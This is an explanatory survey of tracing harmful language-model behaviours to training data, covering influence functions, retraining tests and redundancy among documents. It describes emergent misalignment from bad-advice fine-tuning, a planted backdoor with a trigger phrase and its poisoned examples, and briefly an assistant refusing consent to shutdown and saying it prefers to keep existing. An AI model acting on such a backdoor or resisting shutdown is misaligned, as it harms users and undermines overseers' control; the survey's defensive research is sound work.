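# Tracing harmful model behaviours to training data when many documents teach the same thing

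## What it means to trace a behaviour to training data

Data attribution means estimating how much each training document contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. Researchers use it to debug models, find mislabelled or poisoned data, and put a value on data. It is also useful for AI safety, which is the reason the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives for covering it. A developer who knows which documents taught a model to behave badly can leave them out when training the next one.

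Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to a broad set of test questions were then harmful, even though some of the questions had nothing to do with careers. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one emergent misalignment. If a developer were willing to remove a fifth of the examples, reading them would not help much in deciding which to remove, since all of them are bad advice. But the choice matters, because removing one fifth lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 5 percentage points, while removing a different fifth raised it by almost 10.

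Searching the training text for the model's own words can find passages it has memorised, but a harmful answer need not share any wording with the documents that made it likely. The developer needs to estimate cause and effect. To do that, the developer has to define which documents are candidates, what number represents the behaviour, and what "contributed" means.

### Where in training to look

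Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a broad corpus. Midtraining continues on a smaller, curated mix. For OLMo 3, a family of models with public training data, that mix contains 100 billion tokens and concentrates on mathematics, code, instruction following and reasoning, according to Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. In fine-tuning, the model then learns from examples of the responses its developer wants. Many developers add preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

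These stages can have opposite effects on a model's behaviour. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that a version of OLMo 3 expressed more safety-related values after supervised fine-tuning and fewer after preference training. A developer who has saved the model between stages can therefore narrow the search. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted, which emerged during the preference training of the earlier OLMo 2. The researchers ranked only the preference data, removed the top 30,000 items and repeated only that stage, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining. However, a behaviour that appears late may depend on something the model learned much earlier, and a search of the last stage cannot find that.

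### The behaviour score

Every attribution method explains a number, called the behaviour score, which the researcher has to choose. The simplest choice is the model's loss on one response to one prompt, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that response. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this score for a conversation in which an assistant is asked to consent to being shut down, declines, and says it would prefer to go on existing. They then looked for the training text that made this reply more likely.

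That score is exact, but it covers only one wording of one reply. A developer usually cares about how often a model misbehaves. Paulo and colleagues asked their model 44 questions, collected ten answers to each, and had a second language model grade every answer from 0 to 9. The behaviour score was the share of answers graded below 3, which counted as misaligned.

The attribution methods that take less compute use gradients, so they need a score that changes smoothly as the model's parameters change. A share of graded answers is based on a count, which doesn't change smoothly, so Paulo and colleagues used a surrogate. They subtracted the average grade for each question from each answer's grade, then weighted the gradient for that answer by the result. Harmful and harmless answers therefore enter with opposite signs, and whatever they have in common, such as being in English or having the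 form of advice, largely cancels out.

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much the surrogate matters. They planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model, so that a trigger phrase in certain contexts produced a chosen wrong answer, then tried to recover the poisoned training examples. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.1 for a random one. One attribution method reached 0.48 when the behaviour score was the average loss over the whole response, and 0.87 when the score was the model's raw preference for the answer token alone. Averaging over a long response probably dilutes the effect of the one token that the poison changed. A document is influential only relative to a score, so a poor ranking of documents may come from a poor score even if the attribution method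 works well.

### The leave-one-out effect

What "contributed" means has a standard answer. Let the training set be the documents $z_1, \dots, z_n$, let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that training on all of them produces, and let $\theta^*_{-z}$ be the parameters that result from training again without the document $z$. Write $B(\theta)$ for the behaviour score of a model with parameters $\theta$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ is

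$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = B(\theta^*_{-z}) - B(\theta^*).$$

The sign of a document's effect depends on the score $B$. If $B$ is the rate of harmful answers, a negative effect means the document promoted harm, because removing it lowers the rate. If $B$ is the loss on a harmful answer, the same document has a positive effect, because removing it lowers the probability the model assigns to that answer.

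The idea is older than neural networks. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to statisticians who wanted to know which outlier was shifting a fitted regression line. It suits developers because the question "what would happen without this document?" is close to the one they have to decide. It also requires no theory of how a network stores what it learns, and anyone with enough computing power can check it. It has therefore become the standard for judging other methods. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) gives it as the usual definition of attribution and treats it as the ground truth, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) observes that researchers usually justify improved methods by their agreement with targets of this kind.

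Measuring a document's effect directly requires retraining the model without it, which is impractical to do for every document in a large corpus. Even one retraining per document would not be enough, because training is noisy. Two runs on the same data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or process the data in a different order. Nguyen and colleagues trained small image classifiers on at most a few hundred pictures and found that this noise was often larger than the effect of removing one picture. They advised trusting attribution only when the effect is clearly larger than the noise, which they found was rare.

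The remedy is to average over many runs, which multiplies the computation required. *LoRIF* (2026) measured leave-one-out effects on GPT2-small, which is tiny by current standards, with just 1,024 training sequences. It tested 50 removals with 50 random seeds each, which took 2,550 training runs, including the comparison runs on the full data.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into deep learning a way of estimating the leave-one-out effect without retraining at all. The trick is to turn the removal of a document into a small change of its weight. Let $L(z, \theta)$ be the training loss on a document, and let $\bar{L}(\theta)$ be the average of that loss over all $n$ documents. Suppose that training minimises this average plus a little extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$:

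$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\, \bar{L}(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) \,\big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. In the average, each document already has weight $1/n$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ deletes $z$.

At a minimum the gradient of the whole expression is zero. That has to stay true as $\epsilon$ changes, so the parameters must shift just enough to compensate for the extra pull of $z$. Differentiating the condition with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

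$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction the parameters can move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movement in directions of high curvature and allows more where the curvature is low. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. A single document cannot shift the parameters far in a direction that would worsen the fit to the rest of the data.

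The chain rule carries the shift in the parameters over to the behaviour score, and multiplying by $-1/n$ turns added weight into removal:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla B(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*).$$

This is the influence function. Many papers drop the factor $1/n$ or flip the sign, but neither matters much for a ranking as long as one keeps track of the sign. For example, suppose a model with a single parameter $\theta$ fits 100 numbers under the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The best $\theta$ is their average, say 5, and let the behaviour score be $\theta$ itself. For a data point of 15, the gradient is $5 - 15 = -10$ and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the point will change the average by $-0.1$, which is close to the true change of $-0.101$.

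The product of $\nabla B$ and $H^{-1}$ does not depend on $z$, so a researcher can compute it once per behaviour and then combine it with each document's gradient.

Koh and Liang checked the estimate against real retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and the two matched closely. However, the derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and that the standard repairs move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. Grosse and colleagues accept this and interpret their own scores as estimates of a more local effect, roughly how the trained model would shift if a document were given extra weight while changes to the model's current parameters and outputs were penalised.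 They expect such scores to miss large reorganisations of a network during training.

There is a practical obstacle too. A model with a hundred million parameters has a Hessian with ten thousand trillion entries, which nobody can invert or even store. The best-known methods differ mainly in how they avoid it:

- EK-FAC, with which Grosse and colleagues took influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters, approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, building each layer's block from two much smaller matrices and then correcting its scale along each direction.
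- TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximates the network by a linear model of its randomly compressed gradients, for which a good leave-one-out formula already exists.
- TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does without the Hessian and approximates how much the training steps on a document lowered the loss in question, by adding up products of gradients at saved checkpoints.

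TracIn therefore has a different target from the other two. It measures what a document contributed during training, whether or not the model would have ended up in the same place without it. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines one of the approximations and finds that treating the network as linear introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential documents from uninfluential ones. It also finds that compressing the gradients too much can destroy even that separation.

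### The retraining test

The scores rest on assumptions that don't hold for real models, so researchers need a check that doesn't rely on them. They usually use the retraining test, in which they remove the documents that a method ranks highest, retrain with the same recipe, and measure the behaviour score again. They then repeat the process with an equal number of documents removed at random and compare the results. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, includes this comparison in its definition of a faithful ranking and matches the random seeds across runs.

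The effect of removing documents is easy to misread without a comparison to random removal. Taking away any large part of a dataset leaves fewer harmful examples and fewer training steps, and either can weaken a behaviour. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and its answers were misaligned 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 documents that EK-FAC ranked highest cut the rate by about a third, to 12.2%. Removing 6,000 at random cut it to 13.9%, so using the ranking lowered the rate by less than two additional percentage points.

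In the career-advice experiment, removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed the rate of harmful answers, so Paulo and colleagues could attribute the 5-point drop to the ranking. They averaged over 12 retrainings for each condition to avoid mistaking training noise for an effect. They also repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of training steps, which made almost no difference.

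The test can also rule out a suspected source. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) resumed training a model from a point just before it learned arithmetic, each time leaving out one kind of document. When documents were removed at random instead, the model solved about 130 of 200 problems. Without worked examples it solved none, but without traces of running code it solved 135, so the test detected no contribution from the code traces. Each condition had only two runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 130 and zero is not in doubt.

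A fall in the behaviour score can also mean that retraining has made the model worse overall, so it helps to measure something that should stay the same. Li and colleagues removed the top tenth of examples from their backdoored model's training data, ranked by the better of the two behaviour scores. The backdoor's success rate fell from 81% to about 5% while accuracy on clean questions barely changed, which is about the strongest evidence this kind of test can give.

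An influence function estimates the effect of removing one document, but the retraining test removes hundreds or thousands together. Most methods predict the group's effect by adding up the individual scores, as Park and colleagues note. A method can therefore estimate every leave-one-out effect correctly and still fail the test if the effect of removing the whole group (the leave-group-out effect) differs from the sum. Redundancy is the most obvious cause of such a difference. Pruthi and colleagues warned that when a dataset holds copies or near copies of a document, deleting one of them is likely to change nothing, even though together they are influential.

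## Why removing one document can change nothing

Suppose ten documents in a training corpus recommend the same dangerous medical treatment, and a model trained on the corpus recommends it too. Nothing else in the corpus is relevant to the treatment. Let the behaviour score $h(k)$ be the share of relevant questions on which the model gives the bad advice when its training set contains $k$ of the ten documents. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score is always 0 or 1. In version A, one document is enough to teach the advice. In version B, it takes at least three.

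| Documents left in the corpus | $h$ in version A | $h$ in version B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who removes one document and retrains compares $h(9)$ with $h(10)$. Both are 1 in either version, so each of the ten documents has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Yet the leave-group-out effect of all ten is $h(0) - h(10) = -1$, so removing them together eliminates the behaviour. A bread recipe elsewhere in the corpus also has a leave-one-out effect of zero, so this measure gives the ten documents the same rank as the recipe.

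A developer who tests the ten documents one at a time, putting each back before testing the next, will conclude that none of them causes the behaviour. Removing several at random is not much better. There are 1,023 ways to remove one or more of the documents. Only one of these, removing all ten, ends the behaviour in version A. In version B, 56 do, those that remove at least eight.

A document's marginal contribution depends on which other documents are in the training set. In version A, it is 1 when none of the other nine is present and 0 otherwise. In version B, it is 1 only when exactly two others are present. The leave-one-out effect measures the contribution when all nine others are present, which is 0 in both versions. Individual effects can also add up to more than the combined effect. If the corpus in version B held just three of the documents, removing any one would end the behaviour,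 so the three effects would add up to three times the effect of removing them all.

### When one document covers for its group

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, extend version A to any number of groups. They divide the training documents into groups $P_1, \dots, P_r$ and suppose that a model learns whatever group $P_j$ teaches as soon as its training set $S$ contains one member. If $S$ contains none, the model's error rises by $\rho_j$. The total error is then

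$$R(S) = \sum_{j:\, S \cap P_j = \emptyset} \rho_j.$$

The full corpus covers every group, so the error is zero. Removing one document from a group of two or more leaves another member to cover the group, so the error stays at zero. The leave-one-out effect of every document in such a group is therefore exactly zero, however large $\rho_j$ is. Bai and Zhi want to choose useful data, so for them a missed group is a loss. A developer who wants to remove a harmful behaviour wants the group to be missed, but the arithmetic is the same. An influence function that estimated leave-one-out effects perfectly would give all these documents a score of zero, whereas a Shapley value would not.

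Geometrically, suppose the model represents each document as a vector of features and can reproduce any combination of the vectors it has seen. A new document then adds only the part of its vector that the model cannot already reproduce from the others. If all the vectors are at right angles to each other, each document adds its whole vector, whatever other documents are present. But if ten vectors point the same way, the tenth adds nothing once the model has the other nine.

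Bai and Zhi also tested leave-one-out scores for choosing training data, on a synthetic task with ten classes. A classifier trained on the ten highest-scoring points was right 26% of the time, compared with 60% for ten random points and about 90% for ten points picked one at a time, each for what it added to those already picked. They say rankings of this type can do worse than random selection because points in the same class get similar scores, so the top of the list comes from only a few classes.

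They do not claim that their assumptions hold literally on real data. The crucial assumption is that a single document covers its group completely. They also assume that documents in a group are interchangeable to the model and that all groups are equally large and costly, but they need this for a further theorem about rankings, not for the zero result. Finally, they assume that the right answer varies between groups but not within them. Without that, $R(S)$ still measures coverage but may not track the errors a model makes.

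Complete coverage fails when the documents in a group differ a little. A second document still adds something, but Bai and Zhi show that the amount it adds shrinks with the square of the difference. In their numerical example, a document from a group the model had not seen was worth 0.117, and one from a group it had seen was worth 0.004. A real corpus would therefore probably show many very small leave-one-out effects and few exact zeros.

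Version B departs from the assumption in the opposite direction, since one document alone does not teach the behaviour. Its leave-one-out effects are still zero, because the corpus holds ten documents and the behaviour needs only three. If a behaviour needs $t$ documents, the leave-one-out effects are zero once the corpus holds at least $t + 1$.

Documents also have to be grouped by what the model treats as similar, which may differ from how a person would sort them. Bai and Zhi show this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs divided into four subgroups by type of bird and type of background. The image model they used sorted the pictures mainly by background. When they selected 100 pictures to cover as much of the model's feature space as possible, the selection covered only about two of the four subgroups. Similarly, ten documents that look interchangeable to a reader may teach a model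 different things, and documents with no obvious connection may substitute for one another.

### Thresholds and log-odds

How badly can the sum of individual effects underestimate a group's effect? Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, answer this for a model that needs to have seen enough related examples. Let $a$ be the share of the related documents that are in the training set. The probability of the behaviour is

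$$f = S\big(\alpha\,(a - \beta)\big), \qquad S(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

The S-shaped function $S$ turns any number into a probability, $\beta$ sets the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharp it is. They take $\beta = \tfrac12$ and let $\alpha$ grow without limit, so that the behaviour appears exactly when more than half of the related documents are present. They then average over random training sets, each of which includes any given document with probability $p$ greater than one half. For a group $G$ of the related documents they find

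$$\frac{\text{effect of removing } G}{\text{sum of its members' effects}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{|G|}\left(\frac{1}{2(1-p)}\right)^{|G|-1}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ the bracket equals 5, so each further document in the group multiplies the ratio by nearly 5 once the group is large. This happens because one document matters only in training sets where removing it changes the outcome, and these are very rare when nine tenths of the documents are usually present. Removing a group changes the outcome in many more of them. The formula is best read as an estimate, because its proof relies on approximations that suit a small part of a large collection. The group's effect can also be negligible even when the ratio is large. If 90 of 100 related documents are typically present, removing ten still leaves far more than half, so the effect is negligible despite being many thousands of times the sum of the individual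 effects.

In the ten-document example, the group has a large effect. Suppose again that each training set includes each document with probability 0.9. In version A, a given document matters only if the other nine are all missing, which has a one-in-a-billion chance. The ten average effects therefore add up to one in a hundred million, even though removing all ten documents takes the behaviour from near certainty to zero. In version B, a document matters when exactly two of the others are present, and the ten effects add up to about 0.00003.

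Saunshi and colleagues also give a remedy, which is to change the behaviour score. The log-odds of a probability $f$ are $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, and taking them undoes the function $S$:

$$\log \frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha\,(a - \beta).$$

The right-hand side is linear in $a$, so every document adds the same amount to the log-odds, and the effects of a group add up exactly. For example, with ten documents, $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = \tfrac12$, the probability of the behaviour is 0.99995 when all ten are present and 0.99966 when one is removed. The ten individual effects on the probability sum to 0.003, but removing all ten documents lowers it by almost 1. In log-odds, each document contributes 2 and the group contributes 20.

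This works because log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. When a model is already almost certain to misbehave, the probability can hardly rise, but the log-odds still can. Using log-odds doesn't help with versions A and B as stated, because the probability is exactly 0 or 1 and the log-odds are infinite. A developer who finds no harmful answers in a few hundred samples has the same problem, because the estimated rate is 0.

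The example removes the S-shaped function, but it assumes that every document adds equal evidence before that function is applied, which may not be true in real training. Once a model predicts a fact well, another document stating it has low loss and tends to produce a small gradient, so the tenth document may add much less evidence than the first. The log-odds would then level off too.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether the effects of training examples add up. Saunshi and colleagues trained image classifiers on random halves of 10,000 pictures and measured a margin, which is close to a log-odds, on 1,000 test pictures. For almost half of the test pictures, interactions between training pictures accounted for less than a tenth of the margin's mean square, so adding up the separate effects of training pictures was a good approximation. The approximation was less good for the rest,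 and worst for pictures near the boundary between two answers. If that carries over to language models, adding up the effects of documents would be least reliable for a model that misbehaves about half the time.

The wider literature does not settle the matter either. Hammoudeh and Lowd say that related examples normally have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects. But Saunshi and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments on image classifiers, the effect of deleting examples grew roughly in proportion to their number, or more slowly, with no sign of an exponential gap. They suspect this was because those experiments used margins rather than probabilities.

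### Copies, paraphrases and thinly spread traits

Documents can teach the same thing in at least three ways. They can be exact copies, they can be paraphrases of one another, or thousands of them can each show slight signs of a trait that none of them states. Versions A and B fit exact copies best.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, studied near-copies, which fall between exact copies and paraphrases. They continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on short questions and answers. The data included 1,000 unique records and 500 in groups of five, where each group had a true answer and four versions of it, each with one random token swapped. They trained 1,000 models this way, each on a random half of the records, and compared the loss on a record between models that had seen it and models that had not.

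When Meeus and colleagues prompted the model with the questions, its answers overlapped with the true ones about five times as much for records with near copies as for unique records. Yet training on a record lowered the loss on it by only 0.50 on average if it had near copies, compared with 1.41 if it was unique. The drop in loss alone would wrongly suggest that the model had memorised the repeated records less.

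The average effect fell to about a third of its size for a unique record. If any one copy had the same effect as all five, as in version A, it should have fallen to about a sixteenth, because the chance that a random half of the data contains none of the four near copies is one in sixteen. The near copies were therefore only partial substitutes. The effect fell even though loss is a logarithm of a probability, so a logarithmic score alone does not remove redundancy. However, loss also levels off as the probability approaches 1, and measuring the effect in log-odds might have made the fall smaller.

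In the experiment, the training record with the most influence on a unique record was typically that record itself, with about nine times the effect of the runner-up. For records with near copies, the ratio was 1.3. Meeus and colleagues then looked for low ratios in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and found a picture whose effect on itself was 0.6680, while another picture's effect on it was 0.6681. The two were near duplicates that nobody had planted. Similar values at the top of the list of influences can therefore be a sign of redundancy, although measuring them this way takes a thousand training runs.

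Nobody has a comparable measurement for paraphrases here, but they probably substitute for one another less well than exact copies do, since each has some wording and context of its own. They are also harder to find, because recognising a paraphrase requires judging meaning, while a program can find copies by comparing strings of text.

When a trait is spread thinly across many documents, removing one may have a tiny effect because the others are redundant with it, or because each document contributes only a tiny share. If the examples in the career-advice experiment of Paulo and colleagues had contributed equally and independently, each would have accounted for less than a hundredth of a percentage point of the harmful answers, and removing a random fifth would have lowered the rate by about 9 points. The rate hardly changed, as redundancy predicts. Rosser and Lee's financial-advice experiment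 shows a weaker form of the same pattern. Removing a random half of the training mix removed about half of the bad examples but reduced harmful answers by only about a quarter.

In both experiments, every example in question was plainly bad advice. It is harder for a developer to decide which documents teach a trait such as a slightly deferential tone, because documents have it to different degrees, with no natural cutoff. Those documents also teach many other things, so removing them all could make the model much worse.

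### Small effects in noisy training

Redundancy seldom makes an effect exactly zero in practice, so one might hope to detect what is left by measuring more carefully. Training noise makes this very expensive. Suppose that a developer trains $n$ models with a document and $n$ without it, and that the harmful rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s$. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true effect $d$ to be twice the standard error, the developer needs

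$$n = \frac{8s^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each kind. If the rate varies by 3 percentage points, three runs of each kind are enough to detect a group effect of 5 points. An effect of a tenth of a point takes 7,200. Because $d$ enters as a square, redundancy that cuts an effect to a third multiplies the number of runs by nine.

Nguyen and colleagues studied the sources of noise in their image classifiers by testing whether each measured effect differed from zero. They reported p-values, where a large value means that noise could easily explain the effect. When they trained on 150 handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.33 when the runs started from different random parameters, but 0.025 when only the order of the data changed. This is mildly encouraging for fine-tuning, where every run can start from the same pretrained model. But with 500 photographs, the average was 0.49 even when only the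 order changed, and 0.69 with different starting parameters.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful, arguing that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, and estimated the effect of removing single examples by differentiating through the whole training run. The estimates had almost no correlation with the results from individual retrained models, but the correlation approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of random seeds. The method had detected a real effect that single retrainings were too noisy to confirm.

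The runs with and without an example used independent seeds. One way to reduce the noise is to pair the runs, as *LoRIF* does by giving both the same starting parameters and data order.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude more broadly that removing a document changes the whole distribution of models that training might produce, and that a shift in the average is only one possible change. In a small regression task, they found a data point whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between training runs.

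They also ranked random subsets of two datasets by how much removing each subset changed the average, and again by how much it changed the variance. The top 10% of the two rankings shared only about 10% of their subsets. A document with nine near equivalents might likewise make the harmful behaviour more consistent across runs without changing the average rate of harmful answers, and a test of averages would miss that.

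More runs can reveal a small effect only if there is one. In versions A and B, all ten scores would still be zero however many times the developer retrained without each document. When a leave-one-out score is close to zero, the document may be irrelevant, its effect may be too small to detect, or other documents may produce the same effect without it. The developer can distinguish the last case from the other two only by removing several documents together.

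### Necessary causes and contributing causes

By the leave-one-out test, none of the ten documents is responsible for the bad advice, which seems wrong, since the model had nowhere else to learn it. Philosophers call this causal overdetermination. For example, two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, yet the throws broke it.

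The same problem arises outside machine learning when causes are scored individually. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) presents a measure of how much one moving agent, such as a vehicle, restricts another. When two agents accelerate from either side towards a third standing between them, each scores zero because the other would have hit it anyway, even though together they leave it no safe move. According to the paper, the measure covers only individuals, and such cases call for a notion of group responsibility.

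A document can be responsible for a behaviour in two senses. It is necessary if, with everything else unchanged, the behaviour would not have occurred without it. It contributes if some set of other changes would make it necessary. Work on actual causality, a formal theory of what caused a particular event, calls those changes a contingency set. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) relates the two senses by describing a counterfactual cause (here, a necessary document) as an actual cause (a contributing document) whose contingency set is empty. None of the ten documents is necessary, but all of them contribute. In version A, for example, any one of them becomes necessary after the developer removes the other nine.

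Chockler and Halpern turned this into a graded measure, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes. If $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before a cause becomes critical, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

In version A, $N$ is 9, so each document has a responsibility of $1/10$. In version B, the developer has to remove seven other documents, leaving three, before the next removal ends the behaviour, so $N$ is 7 and each document has a responsibility of $1/8$. The bread recipe never becomes critical, so its responsibility is 0. This measure separates the documents that teach the behaviour from the recipe, which the leave-one-out effect could not do. The responsibilities in version B add up to $10/8$, so they are not shares of a whole.

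The graded measure also seems closer to how people assign blame. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a counting game and then rated each player's responsibility for the result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings better than a simple test of whether the player had changed the result.

Under this measure, each poisoned document looks less responsible as more copies are planted. With ten copies, each has a responsibility of $1/10$, and with a hundred, each has $1/100$. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) addresses a similar loophole for agents that take many actions. Its methods assign responsibility to the agent so that it cannot lower its share by increasing the number of actions that would have to change. The equivalent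 for a corpus is to score sources instead of documents. If all ten documents came from one website, removing that website is a single change, so the website's responsibility is 1.

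## How gradient-based scores behave when a fact is repeated

In versions A and B, each of the ten documents had a leave-one-out effect of exactly zero. An influence function measures a slope instead. For a redundant document, that slope is usually small but not zero, because a real network's probabilities change smoothly.

A model with one parameter is enough to work out how small. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds that the model gives to a harmful answer, so that the answer's probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The training set holds $k$ identical documents that teach the answer, each with loss $-\log p$, and the rest of training pulls $\theta$ towards zero through a penalty of $0.05\,\theta^2$. If a developer removes one copy, the influence function predicts that $\theta$ will fall by

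$$\frac{1-p}{k\,p\,(1-p) + 0.1}.$$

The numerator is the size of one copy's gradient. The denominator is the Hessian, to which every copy adds some curvature.

| Copies | $p$ | Predicted fall in $\theta$, one copy removed | Actual fall, one copy removed | Actual fall, all copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.69 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 0.966 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 3.36 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.0084 | 0.0085 | 5.25 |

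With ten or more copies, the predicted effect of removing one copy is close to the true effect, so the scores are low because removing one copy does very little, not because of approximation error. But the ten scores add up to 0.79, less than a quarter of the effect of removing all ten copies. Measuring the behaviour in log-odds made the effects add up in the threshold example, but it does not help here because each extra copy adds less to the log-odds than the one before.

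An irrelevant document in this toy model would score exactly zero, so the copies would still rank highest. In a real network, every document has some gradient and the Hessian is only approximate, so errors can easily exceed a score of 0.0084. The only document to teach an answer would score about eighty times higher.

### The vanishing gradient of well-learned tokens

Between 1 copy and 100, the Hessian in the example grows less than threefold, while the gradient shrinks to about a thirtieth of its size. The cause is the loss that language models train on. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$, whereas the derivative of the negative log-odds is $-1/(p(1-p))$. Therefore

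$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\;\nabla\Big(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

The cross-entropy gradient points the same way as the log-odds gradient but is $1-p$ times as long, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. It is half as long at $p = 0.5$ and a hundredth as long at $p = 0.99$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues, adds that the log-odds gradient with respect to the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens always has a length between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$. The corresponding cross-entropy gradient is therefore at least 0.5 long at $p = 0.5$ and at most about 0.014 long at $p = 0.99$.

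A token that the model already predicts well produces a small gradient. This is useful in training, since the model has little left to learn from that token, but it is a problem for attribution. A developer often wants to trace the token that completes a statement of a fact, and the model predicts that token better the more often the corpus repeats the fact.

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, described a problem they called saturation, in which an example's gradient stays near zero at every fine-tuning checkpoint because the model already had zero loss on it when fine-tuning began. They also suspected that when pretraining text contains many similar sentences, the influence spreads over all of them and each gives only a weak signal. Adding up gradients from earlier checkpoints, as TracIn does, should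 help if the checkpoints go back to before the model had learned the fact.

### The CATT benchmark

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to vary how often a fact is repeated. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, which it could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. In one task, each fact is a fictitious function that always returns the same value. In the other, each fact is a rule that sorts objects of one category, such as luggage, into one of two queues by a single property, such as whether the item has a red strap.

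For the functions, the model trained on 1 to 50 documents per fact, each about 240 tokens long. A second language model wrote these in seven styles, including tutorials, software tests and cheat sheets, so the documents repeated each fact in different words. The test questions used wording that appeared in none of the documents. With five or more documents per fact, the trained model answered every question correctly.

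Each attribution method then ranked all the training documents for each question. The benchmark reports recall, the share of a fact's $N$ documents that the method placed in its top $N$. With 50 facts, a random ranking has a recall of 0.02 whatever $N$ is. The results for the function task were as follows.

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
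| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, without using the model, and gives rare words more weight. It succeeds here because the function's invented name appears in the question and in every document about the function. A developer tracing a broadly harmful tendency has no such name to search for. TracIn never found much more than a third of the documents, even with eight checkpoints spread across all of training.

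Gradient methods did worse on the queue rules, where none exceeded a recall of 0.32, while BM25 again found everything. In another version of the function task, Yu and colleagues added one-line distractors that copied the question's wording and ended in the right answer but were about a different function. With these distractors, TRAK's recall fell to almost zero at every level of repetition and EK-FAC's never exceeded 0.18, while BM25's stayed at 0.89 or above.

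To find out why, Yu and colleagues scored each token separately, which is possible because a document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' contributions. They concluded that a few tokens contain the evidence for a fact and that averaging over the whole document obscures it. In one document stating a queue rule, the names of objects scored highest, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. When they replaced the cross-entropy gradients with log-odds gradients, the words naming the correct queue scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

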